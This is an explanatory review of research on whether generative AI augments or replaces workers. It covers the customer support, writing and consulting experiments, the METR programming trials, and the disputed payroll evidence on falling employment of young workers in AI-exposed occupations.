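# Does generative AI augment workers or automate their jobs? The empirical evidence

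## What do augmentation and automation mean, and what evidence could tell them apart?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to instructions in ordinary language. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and employers have since used it in customer service, programming, marketing and other office work. Some economists expect AI to take over the work of people in these jobs, while others expect it to make them better at their work and so more valuable to employers. Several economists, notably Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, also argue that the outcome is partly a choice, and that companies and governments should favour AI that makes workers more capable.

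In this debate, automation means using AI to do a task in place of a worker, which economists also call substitution. Augmentation, also called complementary use, means using AI to make a worker's own labour more productive or more valuable. More productive labour is not always more valuable, and much of the disagreement is about this difference. A worker who produces more in an hour may earn more, but the extra output may also lower the price of what they produce or leave the employer needing fewer such workers.

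### Tasks, workers and occupations

Whether software automates or augments can depend on whether one looks at a task, a worker or an occupation. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, uses radiologists as an example. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist can, and a hospital that uses it for this has automated the task. But O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists twenty-six other tasks for radiologists, including comforting worried patients and planning care with other doctors. Software that does all of the reading could give radiologists more time for these tasks and make that time more valuable. In earlier work, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding dates from 2018 and is a poor guide to today's systems, but automating one task can still augment a worker in any job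 where people do some of the others.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks a technology takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping, the easy part of their job, and kept the problem-solving that takes training. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of theirs, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks and bookkeepers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

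Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by how many people can do the remaining work. When a job loses its easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the rest, so pay rises and employment falls. Losing the hard tasks has the opposite effect because more people qualify. They find this pattern across 303 occupations, but concede that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because demand for bookkeeping didn't grow enough as it became cheaper. Under either explanation, it is hard to say whether computers automated or augmented accounting clerks, because their number fell by half a million while those who remained earned more.

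Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) also argue in *The Turing Transformation*, a reply to Brynjolfsson, that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation," even within the same market. London taxi drivers have to pass a test on the city's streets, and most studied three to four years for it. Digital maps then let anyone with a phone find their way around. The paper points out that taxi drivers' pay fell as a result, but that almost anyone with a car could now do the job through Uber or Lyft.

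Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb support this with a simple model in which a job consists of two tasks, only one of which needs a scarce skill, and AI takes over the skilled task. If many unskilled workers are available for the other task, total labour income can rise, even though skilled workers lose their wage premium. But wages can fall if everyone already had the skill, because AI then doesn't open the job to anyone new. The engineers intend to replace a human at a task in both cases, which is why the three economists want policymakers to judge AI by its outcomes rather than by whether its designers set out to automate.

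### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's argument is about power as well as pay. His title refers to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine succeeds if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Imitating people has been a goal of AI research ever since, and the better machines get at it, the better they can substitute for them. Brynjolfsson then draws on the economic theory of contracts, which holds that a person who controls something a firm cannot do without can demand a share of the income and a say in decisions. Workers' knowledge has long been such an asset because no employer could own what was in their heads, but a company can own, transfer and concentrate knowledge held in software.

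A government could still redistribute the gains from full automation. The trap is that the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the machines and would have little means of defending their share, because concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. When AI instead lets people do things they could not do before, the firm still needs them, so they keep their bargaining power.

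Brynjolfsson blames incentives for the push towards automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because humans show that the task is possible. Managers can put a machine into one step of a process without redesigning the rest, and labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. US tax law also favours automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company with no employees pays no payroll tax. Firms that cut jobs also don't pay for the harm to the families and towns around them.

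Brynjolfsson also thinks automation is the less ambitious goal. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their herding, weaving and pottery, they would have had leisure and cheap pots, but their living standards would still have been far below modern ones, which come mostly from goods that did not exist then. The essay is an argument from history and theory, and it does not test whether any given AI tool helps or harms workers. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that the line between complements and substitutes "can be trickier in practice" than in theory.

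Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also want to steer AI towards helping workers, but they set a stricter standard. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), they count only technologies that create new tasks for people as unambiguously good for workers, because a tool that merely speeds up existing work has an uncertain effect on pay. They argue that firms and developers invest too little in technologies that create new tasks, and propose changes to taxes, public grants and competition policy to correct this.

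Joshua Gans, one of the three economists behind the taxi argument, doubts that anyone can apply the standard in advance. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he discusses the example of a teaching aid, which might lead schools to hire more teachers or let more people compete for teachers' jobs. He seems right about prediction, but this leaves open whether data could show afterwards which effect occurred.

### Why a productivity gain does not settle the matter

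Much of the evidence on AI at work consists of measured productivity gains, and a simple calculation shows how little these imply about jobs. Suppose a tool lets each worker in an industry produce 15% more, the average gain that *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found in customer support. Suppose too that labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition forces prices down in line with costs. The price then falls by about 13%, to 1/1.15 of its old level.

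How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. The quantity sold grows by a factor of 1.15^e. Each worker now makes 1.15 times as much, so the number of workers the industry needs changes by a factor of 1.15^e / 1.15, or 1.15^(e−1).

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Change in quantity sold | Change in employment | Jobs left of 1,000 |
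|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −13% | 870 |
| 0.5 | +7% | −7% | 933 |
| 1 | +15% | none | 1,000 |
| 2 | +32% | +15% | 1,150 |

The tool and the worker's experience of using it are the same in every row. Measured by output per hour, the tool augments workers in every row. Yet in the top row 130 of every thousand people lose their jobs, and in the bottom row the industry hires 150 more.

Outcomes have differed across industries. Jet engines enormously increased the passenger-miles each pilot could fly, but Brynjolfsson notes that demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. For generative AI, the demand elasticities are mostly guesswork. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, thought demand for programming could expand massively if it became cheap, but were less sure about advertising.

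The assumptions favour workers in at least two ways. If firms keep their prices the same and take the saving as profit, sales do not grow and employment falls by the full 13% whatever the elasticity. Labour is also rarely the only cost. If it makes up half the cost of the product and the other half stays the same, the price falls by only about 6.5%, and the elasticity must be roughly 2 to keep employment steady. However, the calculation leaves out any new tasks that the technology creates, which could raise employment.

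### What each kind of study can measure

A randomised experiment, in which researchers decide by lot who gets a tool, is the cleanest way to measure what the tool does for a worker. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in whether they have the tool. Noy and Zhang ran such an experiment with 453 professionals recruited online. Random assignment is harder to arrange inside a company, but firms often give a tool to some workers months before others. In these staggered rollouts, researchers can use the workers still waiting as a comparison group.

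The usual method for studying a staggered rollout is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that received the tool with the change in a group that did not. Suppose support agents with a new tool go from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.6, while agents still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months because they are gaining experience. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4 problems an hour.

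This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check how the groups were changing before the tool was introduced. If they were already changing at different rates (a pre-trend), some or all of the later difference may be a continuation of that trend. Similar earlier trends are reassuring but not conclusive, since something else may have affected only one group when the tool was introduced.

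Even a flawless study of this kind measures the output of people who have the job, not how many people the employer will hire next year. Both groups usually work for the same firm, so a decision to stop recruiting would not appear as a difference between them. The study also cannot measure the elasticity of demand, because prices fall when a whole industry adopts a tool, not when a few hundred workers try it. Noy and Zhang write that their own experiment captured "only direct, immediate effects" on productivity.

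Measuring the effect on jobs requires employment records, such as payrolls, tax data and official surveys. These count people in work but seldom record who uses AI. Researchers therefore use AI exposure, an estimate of the extent to which an occupation's tasks could be done, or are being done, with AI. One widely used version has the language model GPT-4 rate each task in O*NET; another counts how often people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for each task. Researchers then commonly sort occupations into five groups, called exposure quintiles, from least to most exposed, and compare how employment has changed in each.

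Exposure alone does not predict job loss. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%, but this includes tasks that AI might either automate or augment. The two clerical occupations that Autor and Thompson compare were both highly exposed to computers, yet employment rose in one and fell in the other. Studies that use exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, as Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* notes, partly because the scores differ.

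It is also hard to establish whether AI caused a change in employment. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs that pay well and require a degree, and other changes affected these jobs around the time ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates had begun to rise in March 2022, the pandemic hiring boom was ending and remote work had spread. Any of these could make employment in exposed and less exposed occupations diverge. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows young workers through US payroll data, reports some pre-trends and presents its findings as descriptive, not causal.

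Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't fails to get around this, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that was already growing, or already planning to cut staff, may choose differently from its rivals. Adoption is also hard to measure. And a firm without AI may lose business to one that has it, which would mean that AI affects the comparison group too.

Researchers also need to look at pay alongside headcounts. From 1980 to 2018, computers seemed to hurt accounting clerks and help inventory clerks if judged only by employment, but the reverse if judged only by wages.

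## What happened when workers were given an AI assistant?

The three main studies of AI assistants at work compared the quantity and quality of people's work with and without an assistant. Two also recorded what people did with the AI's text, which gives some idea of whether the tool helped people do the work or did it for them.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions in chats that typically take about 40 minutes. The AI assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The assistant's developer had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent could see these suggestions, and the agent was free to ignore them.

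The company introduced the assistant mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents first had to take a three-hour course taught by only two people, so members of the same team started on different dates. The study covers 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they seem to have favoured stronger agents. Agents who later received it were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. After adjusting only for date and location, the economists estimate that the assistant appears to raise output by 24%. The estimate falls to 15%, or 0.30 extra problems an hour, when they also adjust for lasting differences between agents and for each agent's experience. The company had earlier run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which could have resolved this selection problem, but the economists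 had no record of who was in the control group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare the 22 agents who got the tool with all the others who had not yet got it, and they found a similar gain.

Most of the improvement came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once, while average customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The gains were very uneven. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more problems an hour, and the least skilled fifth solved 36% more. (The later version of the paper supersedes a 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which gave 14% for the average and 34% for novices and low-skilled agents.) The most skilled fifth did not become measurably more productive. They resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The economists suspect that the suggestions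 distracted these agents or led them to accept adequate replies when they could have written better ones.

This pattern is consistent with the tool spreading the best agents' habits to everyone else. The chats provide some direct evidence for this. Among agents with the assistant, the similarity between the messages of high-skill and low-skill agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. Low-skill agents changed their writing more. The economists call this evidence only suggestive, because customers may also have been asking about different things.

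During software outages, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they had it. Agents who had used it for three months were faster even without suggestions, but only if they had followed the suggestions closely from the start. This looks like learning, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. The estimated time savings were larger during outages than when the assistant was working, so chats during outages probably differed in other ways too.

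The assistant augmented the typical agent's work. Agents remained responsible for the conversation and followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. With the assistant, an agent two months into the job did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Newer agents who had it also seemed less likely to quit, although the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

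The effect on the best agents is harder to judge. The assistant put some of their knowledge into software, the kind of transfer that worries Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Trap*, and novices then needed less time to catch up with them. Experience may have become less valuable to the company as a result, but the study has no data on wages, hiring or overall demand for labour. Managers thought bonuses might have risen, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer worker-hours. Whether it would want to cut hours depends on how many more customers ask for help when support improves.

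### Professional writing

The support agents still wrote most of their own replies, but the participants who used AI in Noy and Zhang's experiment mostly handed in what it wrote.

The 453 participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers, all with degrees. In January and February 2023, each completed two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it for the second. The other half signed up for a document editor of little use for the task, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. Professionals from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group the writer was in, and writers with better grades received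 larger bonuses.

Participants without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut this time by about 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and between 10% and 20% of the control group did.

ChatGPT also made people's results more alike. In the control group, the correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41, so those who did well on the first tended to do well on the second. With ChatGPT, it was 0.14. People with low first grades improved by one or two points, while those with high first grades didn't write any better, and both groups saved about ten minutes.

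Noy and Zhang took a snapshot of each text every minute to see how people worked. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Another 53% said they had edited it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and much of the editing was filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. People who spent longer editing did not get better grades. On average, the participants' texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had included for grading.

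On these tasks, graders saw roughly no value in what people added after pasting in ChatGPT's output. Noy and Zhang still decline to call this evidence of displacement. They note that ChatGPT substituted directly for people's effort on the task but also let the same workers finish much sooner.

The tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well. A short prompt could describe each one completely, and nobody had to check facts or know anything about a particular customer. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked this kind of knowledge. Noy and Zhang therefore expected smaller productivity gains in real jobs, where people would do more of the work. That was a reasonable guess about GPT-3.5, but they also noted that newer versions were more accurate and that companies might build models with the missing knowledge.

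### Management consulting

Consultants do a wider range of tasks, some of which may suit AI much better than others. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) call the boundary between tasks that suit AI and tasks that don't a jagged frontier, because tasks that people find equally hard can lie on opposite sides of it. The paper, first circulated in September 2023, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The experiment used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023.

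The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it. About half the consultants worked on tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it through to launch, in 18 steps that included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know who had used AI also scored their answers about 30% higher. When specialists in shoe design graded the answers again, the difference was larger.

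The size of these gains partly reflects the choice of tasks, which the researchers had tested beforehand to confirm that AI could produce good answers from simple prompts. The experiment had no GPT-4-only group, so it could not measure how much the consultants added. They may have improved on the model's answers or passed them on much as the writers did.

The other half of the consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. They had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient by itself, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 got it wrong when the researchers gave it only the instructions and the material.

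| Condition | Correct answer | Average time | Coherence score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with prompting advice | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it, averaged over the two AI groups. Those who had received advice on prompting did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be chance. Graders found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a manager who judged the work by how well it was argued would have preferred the less accurate group.

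Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that using a single task is a limitation. The result shows that AI can make skilled people worse at something they do well, but not how often this happens in consulting. The researchers revised the case several times until it fell outside the frontier, so the 19-point difference is not an estimate for typical work. It is also a poor guide to current models, because GPT-4 was the best model available at the time and, as the researchers note, any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Consultants could still make the same mistake with newer models, though. Those in the study had everything they needed to solve the case themselves, and many still trusted a plausible answer from the AI.

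The experiment doesn't clearly show that AI augments workers. People clearly contributed on the task that GPT-4 got wrong, but they did better on that task without GPT-4. On the tasks where the combination of person and AI did best, it is unclear how much the person contributed.

### Does AI narrow the gap between workers?

Weaker workers gained the most in all three studies. Many earlier computer systems had favoured skilled workers, so this has encouraged the idea that generative AI will reduce inequality within occupations.

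The evidence is strongest in customer support, where novices improved and seem to have learned something that lasted. The writers' grades converged because most of them handed in much the same thing. If everyone submits ChatGPT's text, the grades no longer reflect differences in writing ability, even though those differences remain. The comparison between stronger and weaker consultants includes only those who had AI. People who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next anyway, so some of the weaker half's extra gain may be chance.

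An experiment with small business owners in Kenya found the opposite pattern. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of the owners a business adviser that ran on GPT-4. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

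That difference probably explains much of the conflict with the other studies. A support agent can send a good suggestion unedited, and a writer can submit a good draft. A shopkeeper has to decide which of several ideas suits the shop, and AI advice helps little if they choose badly. AI seems to narrow gaps between workers when its output is close to the finished product, and may widen them when people have to judge what to do with it. If so, the tasks on which AI equalises workers most may also be the ones that require them least. This is a conjecture from a handful of studies, none of which tested it directly.

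### Newer tools and what workers learn

All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. More recent evidence comes largely from programming and has been difficult to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. In the 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7. The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, although the data are compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%.

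The result was out of date within a year. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate rules out a slowdown. METR considers both unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do unaided. Those were likely to be the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR thinks that programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but its data are weak evidence of how much.

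Programmers who use an AI assistant may learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

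This seems to contradict the customer support study, in which agents who followed the AI most closely learned the most. But those agents used their tool for months and saw how customers responded to each reply. The programmers had at most 35 minutes for the tasks and could finish them without understanding the code.

How they used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked about concepts or wanted the code explained, and the average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, which included leaving all the coding to the AI, the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. However, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and the development of elite skills, points out that the experiment randomized only access to the AI. The programmers chose how to use it, and those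 who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

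## Has AI reduced the employment of young workers?

Novices gained the most from the AI assistant in customer support, but employers may hire fewer novices if each one gets more done. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues look for this effect in the records of ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. They first released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026. They find that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen well behind their employment in other occupations. How much of this gap AI caused is still disputed.

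### What the payrolls show

The main sample contains only firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so firms that join or leave ADP cannot change the totals. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists match job titles to occupations, then use GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks to sort the occupations into quintiles of AI exposure. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and where possible the economists fill the gap with the occupation listed for the same worker in another month.

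Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of early-career workers (aged 22 to 25) fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This difference is the employment gap.

The gap measures how employment in the more exposed occupations changed relative to the less exposed ones, not how many jobs were lost. If employment in the less exposed occupations had not grown, the same fall in the exposed ones would have produced a gap of only 11%. Some young people who couldn't find work in an exposed occupation probably took a job in a less exposed one, which widens the gap twice because it shrinks one group and enlarges the other. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample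 fell by only about 2%, although employment grew in every older age group.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, so there is no sign of economy-wide job loss either. Early-career workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

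The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, voluntarily or otherwise, and departures have fallen at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, because more of them are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but find a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, two groups in which exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new recruits.

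Base pay has barely moved, and the starting pay of young recruits shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could miss some of the adjustment. Autor and Thompson argue that pay should rise if AI takes over the easy parts of a job and fall if it takes over the hard parts. The two effects may be cancelling out, or employers may be slow to change pay.

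In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues named customer service representatives and software developers as examples of exposed occupations in which young people's employment had fallen substantially. This is consistent with the customer support study, because a company may need fewer agents if each one handles more chats.

But the payroll data don't show which firms gave their agents an AI assistant, and companies may employ fewer agents in the United States for other reasons. They can hire abroad, for example, as the firm in the customer support study mostly did. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, charts both occupations by age group and finds the timing of the decline "somewhat surprising", since AI models had very limited abilities in 2022.

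### Why the headline figure changed

The payroll study's latest headline figure of 19% is not directly comparable with the 13% and then 16% reported in earlier versions. The earlier figures came from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that firm-wide staff cuts would not affect the result. The 19% figure is not adjusted in this way. By the newer measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

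Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that since they improved their data processing, the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on how the calculation is set up. Earlier in the year, they had conceded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the within-firm decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. Part of the 19% is therefore probably unrelated to AI. Still, a decline starting in 2024 is arguably more consistent with an effect of AI than one starting in 2022, because the models had improved so much by then.

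### Interest rates and remote work

To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate how far employment growth for early-career workers in the most exposed quintile fell short of that in the least exposed. They then add controls, in effect comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. These estimates use firms with records going back to 2018.

| Control | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
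|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

As a rough guide, an estimate less than twice its standard error could plausibly be due to chance. The difference also remains when the economists leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so the end of a hiring boom in software doesn't fully explain it.

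Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, question whether AI is to blame for young people's difficulties, partly because the timing fits the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases of more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. They argue, as reported in Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), that when the economy slows, firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, so few jobs open up for newcomers. Both are economists at Google, which develops AI.

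Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the estimate at about −18 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects how interest rates affect industries that produce goods. It also doesn't separate young workers from older ones. The control could therefore miss much of the effect of the 2022 rate increases on hiring for office jobs.

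*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, studies industries instead of occupations. It attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025 to monetary policy. That is more than the payroll study's control suggests, but it leaves most of the decline unexplained.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation because it affects largely the same occupations as AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) ranked 683 occupations by exposure to each and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Remote work could plausibly discourage firms from hiring beginners, who need more supervision and learn partly from colleagues nearby.

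Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online professional profiles, and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI or remote work alone, a large difference in exposure to either one predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Places and firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

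In the payroll data, by contrast, controlling for remote work reduces the estimate only from −17.9 to −15.2 points. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that cannot be done from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

The two datasets therefore give conflicting results, and nobody has established why. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler define a junior hire mainly by job title and career history, whereas the payroll study uses age. Payrolls are probably the better record of who has a job, but the payroll data used here cover only the United States and overrepresent large firms. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI, and say their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring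 up to 2025.

### Education and the years before ChatGPT

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree roughly halves the estimate, to −9.1 points. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, the same control shrinks the estimate from −19.3 to −5.9 points, and it is no longer statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, damaged the prospects of young graduates, which would reduce employment in exposed occupations because they employ so many of them. Another is that AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire from courses and textbooks. In that case education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the economists want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, about −18 and −9, as the ends of a range.

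Their results by type of occupation give some support to both explanations. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined overall, and exposure to AI makes less difference. This looks like a general shortage of graduate jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment has grown in the least exposed occupations and fallen in the most exposed, which a shortage of graduate jobs cannot easily explain.

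The timing of the decline raises further doubts about whether AI caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in each group of occupations would be claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, this risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. It also followed interest rates so closely that, once they were accounted for, the period after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more.

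But those records are a poor test of the payroll finding because they cover workers of all ages who have lost a job. The employment gap in the payroll data comes from young people who were never hired, and many new graduates cannot claim unemployment benefits.

Frank and colleagues therefore also examined the LinkedIn profiles of more than ten million graduates. Even before ChatGPT appeared, those who finished in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to enter the jobs most exposed to AI. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally. This again suggests that graduates were struggling for reasons not specific to AI.

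The payroll study has a similar pre-trend. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as office work held up better in the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that about 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment in the exposed occupations below its pre-pandemic level.

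If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped at that point, but it continued for more than three years. This is good evidence against the claim that the whole decline is an after-effect of the pandemic. It does not show that AI caused the remaining 17 points, and the firms' records start too late to show what was normal over a longer period.

### Is the gap as large in the rest of the economy?

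ADP's payroll data underrepresents firms with fewer than ten employees and overrepresents workers in occupations exposed to AI. If young people are finding jobs at small new companies instead, the data would show a decline in their employment that didn't happen nationally.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth for young workers was 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, a gap not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the ADP sample, the gap was 13.2 points.

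The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the difference was 23.1 points at ADP's clients and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed occupations did 7.4 points worse in the payrolls but 24.5 points better in the survey. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights responses to count immigrants better, which may explain part of the disagreement. Without weights, the overall difference in the survey grows to 4.7 points, still far below the payroll figure. The evidence for a large decline is therefore much stronger for young people in white-collar industries than for young people in general.

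Tucker also found a decline in government records, which come from employers across the country but classify workers by industry and state, not occupation. In the 20% of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. Reduced hiring was again the main cause. Hiring dropped immediately after the launch, but Tucker also found some evidence that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

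Such a quick drop is hard to attribute to the use of AI, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Employers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have caused the drop.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

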